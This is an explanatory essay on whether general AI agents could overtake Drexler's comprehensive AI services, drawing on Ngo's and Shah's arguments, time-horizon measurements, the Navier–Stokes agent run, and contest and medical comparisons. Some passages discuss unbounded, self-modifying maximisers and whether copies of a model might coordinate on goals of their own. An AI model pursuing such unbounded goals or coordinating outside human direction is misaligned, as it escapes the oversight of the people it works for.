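# Whether research on general AI agents could overtake a world of specialised AI services

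## The forecast of AI services and the scenario in which agents overtake them

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler forecast a growing collection of AI systems, each with a bounded job, that together could do any task. He wanted this model to replace the picture of a single all-purpose artificial agent, which most writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied within the month in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) and in the discussion below it. In his scenario, services spread through the economy but never cover the hardest work, other researchers keep trying to build general agents, and those agents eventually overtake the services.

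### From automated research to comprehensive services

The older view goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1966 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explored what would happen if this loop of improvement ran inside one agent that kept rewriting itself. Drexler accepted the loop but saw no reason to put it inside an agent.

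Drexler's unit of analysis is the AI service. Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined it as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The bounds apply to the task, so a service can still draw on any amount of knowledge. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A system that translates chemistry books does better with more knowledge of chemistry, and probably of history and psychology, but it only turns one string of characters into another. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that came before the report, Drexler (2018) described such a system as superintelligent but not an agent. Other services are agents. A self-driving car, for example, plans and acts, but its task ends when the passenger gets out.

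Drexler (2019) argued in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, presented at a workshop that January, that services add up to general intelligence. The argument is a series of questions and answers, beginning with where AI systems come from, which is research and development. Developers pick a problem, define a range of possible designs, write down an objective, and run an optimisation method until it yields a system that does the task. People do all of that work, and Drexler hypothesises that AI will in time automate every kind of human work, including AI development.

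He could cite early examples. By 2017 researchers were using reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples, to find neural-network designs that beat those designed by people. But he expected fundamental innovations and the choice of what to search through to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

As automation proceeds, better components speed up the development of the next ones. This feedback loop may be very fast, but it runs through the tools of a whole field, much as better machine tools help to make better machine tools, and does not require any single program to improve itself.

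The collection becomes general because it includes services that develop new services. Suppose a fruit importer wants to predict which of its containers will arrive spoiled, and no such system exists. One service turns the request into a specification and asks the importer questions about it. Others propose designs, train a predictor, look for its failures and monitor it after release. Sometimes no new training is necessary, because existing services can do the job in combination. This requires another service, orchestration, in which software or a model splits a job, assigns the parts to several models or tools, and combines the results.

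The collection of services can take on any task, although no single service can. In Drexler's account, comprehensiveness, the C in CAIS, provides the generality that the G in AGI stands for. He pictured the services as tiles on a floor made up of all possible tasks. A specialised system, built or trained for one task or a narrow family of tasks, covers a small tile, and a broad service covers a larger one. Gaps are tasks for which nobody has built a service yet. Services that build services cover very large tiles, but they take longer and need more detailed instructions.

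The argument makes it quite believable that automated development would quickly widen the range of tasks that AI services cover. But services would cover any task only if the opening hypothesis holds for every research task, including producing fundamentally new ideas. If a person were still needed for one step in a hundred, automation could still speed up development enormously, but it would leave gaps in coverage wherever that step came up.

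### Why Drexler saw little use for general agents

A natural objection is that some part of this arrangement must itself be a general intelligence, or the arrangement could never master a task that nobody foresaw. Drexler replied that "intelligence" covers both the ability to learn, as when people call a child intelligent, and competence, as when they call an expert intelligent. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems.

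In humans, learning and competence come together, but software developers routinely separate them. They train a system, freeze it, and release copies that do not learn while in use. Drexler again uses the example of self-driving cars. Many thousands of cars send their experience to one centre, which trains a better driver and sends it to all of them as a download. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. The development process can therefore include a very general ability to learn while every product stays narrow. A system able to learn anything would still not be competent at everything, because time, data and computing power are always limited.

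Shah thought this left out the case that worries people most, a system that keeps learning or planning while in use, for instance by using an external memory. That seems right. Drexler showed that developers can separate learning from competence, but he did not settle whether customers will prefer products built that way.

Drexler then made his boldest claim, that general agents "offer no compelling value", which is the title of the report's twelfth section. People had thought such agents unavoidable for two reasons. Self-improving AI might produce them whether or not anyone wanted them, or they might be so useful that nobody could resist building them. Drexler answered the first argument by saying that AI development can speed itself up without an agent. He answered the second by saying that buyers want results, such as a spacecraft design or a proof, and that if services can deliver all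 the results, an agent adds little except difficulty and risk. Services also have some engineering advantages, because developers can test the components separately, reuse the reliable ones, and have rival systems check each other's work.

An agent cannot, by definition, offer services beyond the scope of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), because the full collection already does everything. Drexler wrote that anyone who expects otherwise has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as infeasible. An agent could overtake the full collection only by providing the same services better, faster or more cheaply. The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent could overtake a collection that doesn't do everything.

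The kind of agent also matters. A general agent is a single AI system that can plan and carry out most cognitive tasks over long periods. Researchers measure the length with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. The term "open-ended maximiser" is narrower and means a unified, self-modifying agent that pursues a long-term goal without bounds. A system that writes a firm's software one week and plans its clinical trial the next, each to a deadline and a budget, would be a general agent but not a maximiser. It would even count as a very broad service under the definition above. The same system would become a maximiser if it were given the standing goal of making the firm as much money as possible, forever, and the freedom to rewrite itself.

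Drexler's case is mainly against the maximiser. In his 2018 talk, he said that "agents are great" and that the question was what kind and for what scope. After corresponding further with Drexler, Shah found it useful to ask separately whether a system is modular and transparent or integrated and opaque, and whether it has long-term goals. He disagreed with Drexler about the first and was unsure how far they differed on the second. If general agents do overtake specialised services, Drexler will have been wrong about how developers assemble advanced AI, but this won't imply that maximisers will follow.

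In the same twelfth section, Drexler wrote that AGI will probably come about "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to achieve it, and that powerful services would lower the barriers to it. He also described AGI as a possible branch off the path of automated research. His forecast was mainly that services would come first and that agents would later enter a world that already had superintelligent advice and security.

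Four years later, Drexler revisited his forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, in light of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but LLMs were general models. A general model is a single trained model that handles many unrelated tasks, such as translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions, whether or not it acts on its own. Drexler still thought the services picture fitted, because developers adapt these models to particular jobs. But he now thought that general agents could be developed more directly than he had expected, and probably would be. He also accepted that LLMs had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that giving one system broad abilities makes it more complex. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful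 unitary agents offer superior value.

### Ngo's reply and his scenario

Ngo posted his reply, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on his blog and on an AI safety forum on 12 January 2019. He had discussed the model with Drexler several times and agreed with much of it. He was broadly sympathetic to the claim that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. This could happen, for example, if deep learning keeps succeeding wherever training data are plentiful but does not produce general reasoning. A system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases without understanding the law as they do.

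His doubts in *Comments on CAIS* were mostly about joining services together. To write the post, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge. He did not see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. He expected modular systems (separate parts whose roles and connections people have specified) to lose to systems trained end to end, which developers train as a whole on the final result and which learn their own division of labour. He also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is probably more efficient to unify them, and even more efficient if the unified system can pick up a new task quickly without retraining, though he thought such a system would no longer be a service.

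The post then draws the very strong conclusion that unified agents that maximise without bound would eventually overtake even a superintelligent system of services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and optimise harder for self-improvement. This claim is about maximisers, and it assumes that Drexler's complete collection of services exists.

In the discussion underneath, Ngo gave a milder scenario that is easier to check against events. He had written that CAIS was a poor model of the period that worried him most, and Shah asked what he was comparing it with. Ngo answered with a scenario in which only the first half of CAIS comes true. Every industry uses powerful supervised learning, which is training on examples with known answers. Reinforcement learning handles tasks that are as constrained and well defined as games, or that need no more thought than most physical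 labour. But no AI can independently do the most complex cognitive work, such as fundamental research or passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's). Basic research on general agents continues roughly in parallel, and the agents eventually overtake the services.

Shah agreed that this was a good model but did not think it clearly better than CAIS. In 2019 neither had much evidence beyond precedent. Ngo put most weight on evolution, which produced general intelligence in individuals with open-ended goals. Shah gave more weight to the history of technology, in which ordinary research and development has produced new capabilities, though he conceded that evolution deserved some weight. They agreed that one crux was how far complex tasks break down into separable parts.

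They disagreed less than it seems. Shah had already predicted in his summary that services would come first, since structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. He also predicted that a single integrated agent would then outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one. But he doubted that the services would still be incomplete when that happened.

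### The four premises

Ngo offered his scenario as a vague picture and did not break it into parts. It needs at least four things to be true:

1. Services stay incomplete. Fundamental research is the case to watch, because Drexler's own loop needs it as an input. If services come to do it well, they can help to fill whatever gaps remain.
2. Research on general agents continues. Drexler supplied two motives himself, scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition, while denying that economic or military competition calls for such agents.
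3. The research succeeds. Drexler associated AGI with conceptual breakthroughs and expected services to grow by increments.
4. The agents then outcompete the services. It is not enough for them to exist. Overtaking means that general agents do better than collections of specialised services on the tasks that matter, by a test stated in advance, and the services will have been improving in the meantime.

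The first and third premises are in tension. Any advance that makes AI services better at research brings general agents closer, but it also helps close the gaps in those services that the agents are supposed to exploit. The scenario therefore requires agents to arrive while the services still fall short.

The scenario can also be fairly doubtful even if each of its four premises is plausible. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the scenario a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 90% each, the chance is about 66%.

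The outcome depends on which premise fails. If the first is false, the result is roughly Drexler's forecast, although maximisers could still overtake a complete collection of services if Ngo's stronger claim is true. If research on general agents stops or never succeeds, people keep doing the hardest work themselves, with very good tools. If only the fourth premise fails, general agents exist as one product among many, which is compatible with Drexler's model.

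## Deciding what would count as overtaking

Judging whether general agents have overtaken specialised services requires a test stated in advance. Choosing one is hard because the phrase "general agent" covers several properties that can occur separately. For example, a system can answer questions on almost any subject but do nothing until asked, or work for days but pursue only the goal it was given. People who care about different properties have looked at the same AI systems and disagreed about which approach is winning.

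### Five properties of an AI system

Breadth is the range of unrelated tasks that one system can handle. An economy full of AI services covers a wide range of tasks collectively, so wide coverage is evidence for general agents only when a single trained system provides it.

Internal integration is the extent to which a system has learned its own division of labour instead of following one that people specified. It is easy to confuse with breadth. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 end to end as one network, but its only job is to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. A help desk that routes each customer to one of a dozen separate models would be fairly broad but hardly integrated.

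The length of independent action is the size of job that a system can finish before a person has to step in. Time horizons measure it by how long the job would take a skilled person, though the AI may finish much sooner. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2. A tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

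A success rate also means little unless we know how much help was allowed. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully over six months.

A goal is bounded if the job has an end, such as a deadline, a budget or a finished product. A bounded job can still be long, such as a clinical trial that may take ten years. A program told to increase its owner's wealth forever has an unbounded goal, even if each trade takes a second. We can learn little about this property from benchmarks, because they mostly use well-defined, self-contained tasks. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that goals may change along the way.

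The last property is who picks the problem, approves the plan and can stop the work. People can keep these decisions even when AI does most of the work. According to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, agents at OpenAI now put in 3.1 workdays for each workday of a human researcher, but people still oversee research priorities and the evaluation of results.

### Four systems compared

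A protein-structure predictor and a general model answering single questions are easy to place. The longer jobs need more care.

In early 2026, models reached software tasks that would take a person roughly a day. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate by METR, the evaluation group where she works, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had about a 50% chance of completing a software task that would take a person 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, too wide to support much more precision than "about a day", because the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks, leaving few long ones to show where it would fail.

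The Navier–Stokes result is the hardest case to classify. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof within 88 hours of the first agents starting.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system of coordinating agents that all ran on one internal model, which was still in training. When a further-trained version became available partway through, the researchers switched the agents to it. They also used other AI systems in supporting roles. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pool the best ideas from different groups of agents, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into the proof-checking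 language Lean.

People directed the work at several points. They chose the problems and asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the new solution in their prompts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traced the agents' approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows out of infinitely many smooth layers. So the agents did not work without guidance for the whole 88 hours from launch to proof.

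Moving the agents took only a new prompt. Specialised systems could not be moved this way, because a translator, for example, cannot take over from a fraud detector. The agents were general and interchangeable, but the organisation around them was modular. People set up the groups, and the agents cooperated by sending messages. They sent 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents had worked throughout, they would have sent an average of 270 each, or about one every 20 minutes.

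| System | Breadth of one system | Internal integration | Length of independent action | Goal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow | High: one network trained end to end | One prediction | Bounded | A person picks the protein |
| General model answering single questions | Very broad | High: one model produces the answer | One answer | Bounded | A person asks each question |
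| General model working for a day on software | Very broad | Fairly high: one model using outside tools | About a day of skilled human work, with roughly even odds of success | Bounded | A person sets the task, and the model chooses most steps |
| About 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes | Very broad | Mixed: copies of one model, in groups that people arranged | Up to 88 hours by the clock, with human redirection | Bounded | People chose the problem and moved agents, and the agents worked out the mathematics |

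Breadth and length change a great deal from the top of the table to the bottom, but the goal column does not change, and a person chose the job in every row. The table therefore shows a large move towards general agents when judged by breadth and length, but none when judged by goals.

Ngo's milder scenario depends mostly on the range of work an agent can do and how long it can keep working. An agent that can do most cognitive work over long periods could displace specialised services even if people assigned every job and set a deadline for it. Bounded goals do count against his stronger claim, which was about agents that maximise without bound.

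### Opposite readings of the same record

The argument over Drexler's forecast began well before agents could do a day's work. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett still agreed with many parts of the 2019 report, perhaps even its core. But he thought it had left out foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. The report had given him the impression that companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, though he allowed that Drexler might not have intended this.

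Barnett used invented numbers to show why this matters. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion and automation spreads slowly. If $999 billion instead buys a general system that developers can adapt to each task for another $1 billion, ten tasks cost about $1.01 trillion, and once the first is done the rest follow quickly. Developers then get much of the general ability from one model, without first having to build up a large collection of services.

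This seems to merit correcting the forecast, at least on breadth. But Barnett presented it as an update and not a refutation, and he credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unified entity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected to that credit in the comments. He replied that every copy of ChatGPT was identical, with the same memories and more or less the same values. Nobody had ever doubted that an AI could be copied, he said, so in the sense that mattered there were only a handful of AIs. Drexler had depicted a modular world in which people combine services as they combine software products and businesses today. Kokotajlo wrote that the field could have gone that way, but instead three big labs had three big foundation models, and systems were becoming more unified.

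Barnett answered that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was still a bounded service that did not plot or coordinate with its other copies to achieve long-term goals. He also compared it to human labour, which people still organise into specialised jobs even though human assistants are very general. The two then argued about what "unified entity" had meant. Barnett conceded that the term was somewhat ambiguous, and Kokotajlo complained that Barnett was retreating to a narrower claim than his original one. Kokotajlo was talking mostly about integration and sameness, and Barnett about goals and coordinated action, so both could be right about GPT-4.

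The Navier–Stokes run adds evidence that neither Barnett nor Kokotajlo had. In 2023 Barnett could fairly say that nobody had yet observed groups of GPT-4 copies coordinating. Now thousands of copies of one model have worked together on one problem, which fits Kokotajlo's picture better than it fits a market of different specialised services. But OpenAI's researchers supplied the shared goal, so the run is very weak evidence about whether copies would share a goal of their own.

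Drexler took almost the same facts as support for his model. His 2023 update already relied on how easily developers can adapt a general model to a particular job. He also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and evolve into "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents".

By January 2026 Drexler was more confident. He wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that systems with many components had become dominant, that orchestration had become central, and that so-called agentic workflows organise task-focused behaviour rather than the autonomous pursuit of goals. He thought his framework had anticipated this direction. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, similarly credited him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first appear as a set of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable independent agent.

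Drexler is right about goals and about how people organise the work. The Navier–Stokes run had separate groups, a bounded assignment and people choosing where to direct effort, much as he described. His evidence that compound systems are dominant is weaker. His footnote cites a February 2024 post by Berkeley AI Research, which found that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components. We can't tell from this whether the components are different specialised models or copies of one general model, which is the point in dispute.

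His reading also makes the forecast very hard to refute. If a general agent with a deadline counts as a service, and a coordinating service may grow into the functional equivalent of a general agent, almost any commercially useful agent will fit the model. The forecast is still informative about safety, because bounded goals and human direction matter a great deal to safety, but it no longer predicts whether customers will get one general system or many specialised ones.

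### Tests to state in advance

The most direct test is whether general agents or specialised systems do the hardest tasks better. A forecaster would list the tasks, then compare the best general agent with the best specialised system or combination of systems available for each. The list should include tasks whose results are hard to judge, because a forecaster may be tempted to include only those that are hard to solve but easy to check.

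That choice could reverse the verdict, because an AI can help solve a famous mathematical problem and still fail at deciding what is worth measuring. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

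Even a task that sounds definite can be vague. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that AIs would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AIs proved a series of theorems, she decided the forecast had failed, but in *hurtling through 2026* she found the question more ambiguous than she had assumed. For example, adding "with no human author responsible for the main idea" to the forecast could change the answer.

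A broader test is whether general agents do most of the paid work that AI performs. That work would be better measured by the hours of human work replaced, or the money paid, than by the number of tasks. Suppose that in one month a specialised scanner reads 900 invoices, each of which would take a clerk a minute, and a general agent writes 100 market analyses, each of which would take a person six hours. The scanner does 90% of the tasks, but the agent replaces 600 hours of human work and the scanner only 15, so the agent's share of the hours is about 98%.

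A common mistake in applying this test is to infer from benchmark scores how much work AIs actually do. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. The models and tasks differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, Naam seems right in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside AI companies is messier than the benchmark tasks and that AIs can do only shorter stretches of it.

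The remaining test is whether developers build a specialised system or instruct a general one when a customer needs something that no AI has done before. This test comes closest to the original disagreement, because Drexler expected services to grow by building further services. Its results are also the easiest to miscount, because extra training on a general model looks like specialisation to Drexler and like the power of general models to Barnett. It would be better to count three cases separately: instructing a general model without changing it, training a general model further, and training a separate system.

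In a fourth case, which is harder to classify, the fruit importer who wants to predict spoiled containers asks a general agent, which writes and trains a small predictor for the job. The product is specialised, but the importer no longer needs specialised development services to get it. This counts as overtaking if the test is what meets new demands, but not if the test is what runs every day afterwards. A forecaster has to choose the test before seeing which one gives the more convenient answer.

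Changing the definition after the result is the most damaging error in all of these tests, and it can happen without bad faith. In 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus asked *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The question required a single unified system, not sub-systems "cobbled together", that could pass a Turing test, a language test, a school mathematics exam and a video-game challenge. The site later relabelled this question "weakly general AI" and gave the original name to a harder one. In July 2026 the 2020 question was still open, and Metaculus forecasters expected an answer in September 2027. Anyone who remembered only the name could wrongly conclude that artificial general intelligence had moved further away, but readers can see from the written criteria that the name now refers to a different question.

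A definition can also be so loose that whoever wrote it can hardly fail to meet it. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had met its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person a few days. As Gear Live (2026) pointed out, the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed only one in ten such tasks might satisfy it.

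A more specific forecast about overtaking could avoid most of these problems. One such forecast would be "By the end of 2028, outside judges who do not know which system did the work will prefer the best general agent to the best combination of specialised systems on at least 30 of these 50 named tasks, with no human help after the start and at no more than twice the cost."

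## Testing general models against specialised systems on the same tasks

Forecasts about general agents overtaking specialised services depend on whether one general system can beat a combination of specialised systems at the same job. Ngo, Shah and Drexler each took a position on this when there was little to measure. Researchers have since compared the two directly, mostly in programming contests and medicine, and which one wins depends on the kind of task.

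### The case for training one system on the whole job

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo allowed that a general system might well contain modules, as a brain has lobes, but he objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others. He argued that people aren't smart enough to know what the best cognitive structures look like, so a system limited to structures they understand will lose to one that learns its own.

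Shah first based a similar view on computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end training had replaced pipelines that people designed. Two years later he gave a more careful version, in which each task has some level of data, model size and computation above which an end-to-end system beats a modular one, at least on cases like those it trained on. Below that level the modular system usually wins, because its designers have supplied structure that the other system would have to learn. The level rises with the difficulty of the task, so at any given time modular systems do the hardest tasks that AI can do. Over time, end-to-end systems take over the older tasks, while people apply modular systems to new, harder ones.

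As an invented example, let x be the base-10 logarithm of computation, so that adding 1 to x means using ten times as much. Suppose a modular system scores 70 + 2x on some task and a general one scores 40 + 8x. The general system starts 30 points behind and gains 6 points on the modular one with every tenfold increase, so they meet at x = 5, where both score 80. If the modular system scores the same on a harder task but the general one scores only 20 + 8x, they meet at x = 8.3, which takes about 2,000 times as much computation as on the first task.

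Someone who compared the two systems only at x = 6 would find the general one 6 points ahead on the easier task and 14 points behind on the harder one. Both results would be correct, but they wouldn't be enough to tell that the gap on the harder task was closing.

The slopes matter far more than the starting points. If the general system gained 4 points with each tenfold increase in computation instead of 8, the crossing on the easier task would move from x = 5 to x = 15. Reaching it would take ten billion times as much computation, so in practice it might never happen. Shah's claim therefore requires general systems to keep improving faster than modular ones.

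The example also assumes that the two systems have nothing in common, but many modular systems are now built around a general model. Suppose the surrounding software adds 10 points to the score of any model it contains. The scores are then 40 + 8x and 50 + 8x, and the lines never cross. The model on its own catches up only if the bonus shrinks as newer models learn to do what the software did for them. The useful measurement for these systems is therefore how the bonus changes from one generation of models to the next.

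Shah made an exception for situations unlike the systems' training, where he thought structured systems would cope better. He expected the pattern to hold until AI reached human level or a little beyond, and took no view on what would happen after that.

### Drexler's case for combining parts

Drexler asked what it would mean to train a system end to end on everything. Holding a conversation, driving a car and doing AI research have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. Broad ability therefore consists of many end-to-end tasks, and he saw no reason to expect much gain from learning them all in one undifferentiated system. In 2019 researchers still found it hard to transfer learning from one video game to a similar one.

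He also thought that training a system on a single job misses things. Children rarely chase balls across roads, so a system trained only on driving may never learn to expect it. But children often chase balls in playgrounds, and a separate component trained on how people behave in all kinds of places could supply what the driving data lack.

In correspondence with Shah, Drexler added that direct links between distant skills, such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, are probably sparse. He attributed this to the tasks themselves, while Shah suspected that it came from how people divide up large jobs, which they do because no single brain can learn enough to do the whole job.

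Developers can still train the parts together. Drexler proposed representing tasks and services as points in a shared mathematical space, using joint training to place each task near a service that can handle it. He also cited a translation system built as a mixture of experts, in which a trained component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. These networks came to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning them roles.

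That last example supports Ngo's view at least as much as Drexler's. In *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) suggest a useful distinction: parts trained together in one process form a single model, while parts connected by something outside that process form a compound system. By this definition, a mixture of experts trained together is one model. Its success is good evidence that dividing the labour helps, as Drexler said, but also that training can produce this division without people specifying it, as Ngo argued.

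In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler concedes that training models to learn everything at once "has proved unexpectedly powerful", but he still expects large general models to delegate the details to smaller specialists. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He blames the slow spread of specialised models mainly on a shortage of people who know both machine learning and a field such as cardiology, and he expects AI assistance to make up for that shortage.

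Drexler's essay is better as an argument than as a survey. Its evidence that the industry has already reorganised around orchestration is a footnote that one AI model wrote from another model's report. Drexler disclosed this, said he had not checked it, and asked readers not to cite the details as facts.

### Programming contests

The cleanest comparisons come from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest. It has six problems worth 100 points each, all divided into subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem. Hidden tests determine the scores, so nobody has to judge quality.

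OpenAI's researchers reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) how a strategy designed by people compared with one that a model had learned. They started with o1, a general model trained by RL to reason at length before answering. They gave it more RL on programming and then built a contest strategy around it, calling the result o1-ioi. The strategy had several steps:

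- Split each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 candidate programs for each.
- Run the candidates on test inputs that the model had written, and group together those that gave identical outputs.
- Rank the groups with a learned score and penalties for failed tests.
- Submit the best candidates in rotation, starting with the hardest subtasks.

At the 2024 Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. Choosing 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added nearly 60 points. The researchers later gave the same problems to o3, the next general model, without the elaborate strategy. They generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken o3 the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

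Ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, can be used to separate the effects of each step. The original o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised it to 1807, and adding the full contest strategy raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without that strategy. It had learned some of the same tricks on its own, such as often checking answers to hard-to-verify problems by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of its faster solution.

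This looks much like Shah's moving boundary, but o3 also had more training than o1-ioi, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the human strategy. It also doesn't show how well o3 would have done with a good strategy. If the bonus from such a strategy had disappeared, adding one to later models should help little.

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) still used a similar method of grouping, ranking and rotating submissions in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. The method took gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems.

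The same group at the chip company NVIDIA went further the next year. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained two of NVIDIA's general models on 22,000 contest problems, using worked solutions from another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The larger of the two became Ultra-CC. They then compared the specialised models with general ones on a single attempt at each problem:

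| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 (university contest) | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's larger general model, before specialising | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC, the same model after specialising | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the general model that supplied the solutions | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2, a general model | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

The specialised model scored higher than the model it was built from on every test, but GLM-5.2, a general model, still beat the specialised one by 8 to 15 points. A customer choosing between the two for a single attempt would have done better with the general model.

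Ficek and colleagues improved the specialised system, Ultra-CC, by adding a loop called GenCorrect. In each round, the loop generates up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another and uses their scores to write the next batch. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. On the 2025 problems, the loop raised Ultra-CC's score from 304 to 502 out of 600. The researchers then adapted the system specifically for the 2026 Olympiad and ran it unofficially during the contest, under the same time, internet and submission limits as the contestants. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

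Most of the gain came from the loop, which added 198 points on the 2025 problems, compared with about 31 from specialised training. The loop doesn't require a specialised model, and GLM-5.2 might have scored even higher inside it.

The loop is also less prescriptive than the strategy around o1-ioi. It gives the model the whole problem and lets the model, rather than people, decide which subtasks to attack, much as Ngo would have predicted. As a result, it needs far fewer attempts. The loop still adds outside information in the form of the contest's own scores. More training can't replace that information, because a model cannot know how the hidden tests will mark a program until it submits one. But a general agent with permission to submit programs and read the scores could run much the same loop itself.

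### How models absorb the systems around them

The move from o1-ioi to o3 has precedents. Schiestle and Imbrie collected cases in which developers first improved a compound system and then trained a model to do the same thing on its own. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network for both. Users found that language models gave better answers when told to reason step by step, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do so unprompted. Many systems use one component to look up documents and another to write the answer, but the OneGen model does both in a single pass.

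Each new model also makes new compound systems possible. The result is a cycle in which people build a structure, a better model makes it unnecessary, and people build another structure around that model. This cycle fits Shah's picture well. But Schiestle and Imbrie chose their cases to illustrate a pathway, so we can't use them to estimate how often models absorb a structure or how long it takes.

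AlphaGo Zero was more integrated than AlphaGo but still played only Go. Successes of end-to-end training like this one count against Drexler's view of how developers will build advanced AI, but they show an advantage for general agents only if one system learns many tasks and still beats the specialised systems at each.

### Medicine

In medicine, two 2026 studies of competing products reached opposite conclusions. A team at NYU Langone Health tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer clinicians' questions, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. heise online's *Medicine* reported that the general models won all three parts of the study.

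According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, both clinical tools. In open-ended health conversations, the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, and the clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%. The third part of the testing used questions that physicians had asked in their own work.

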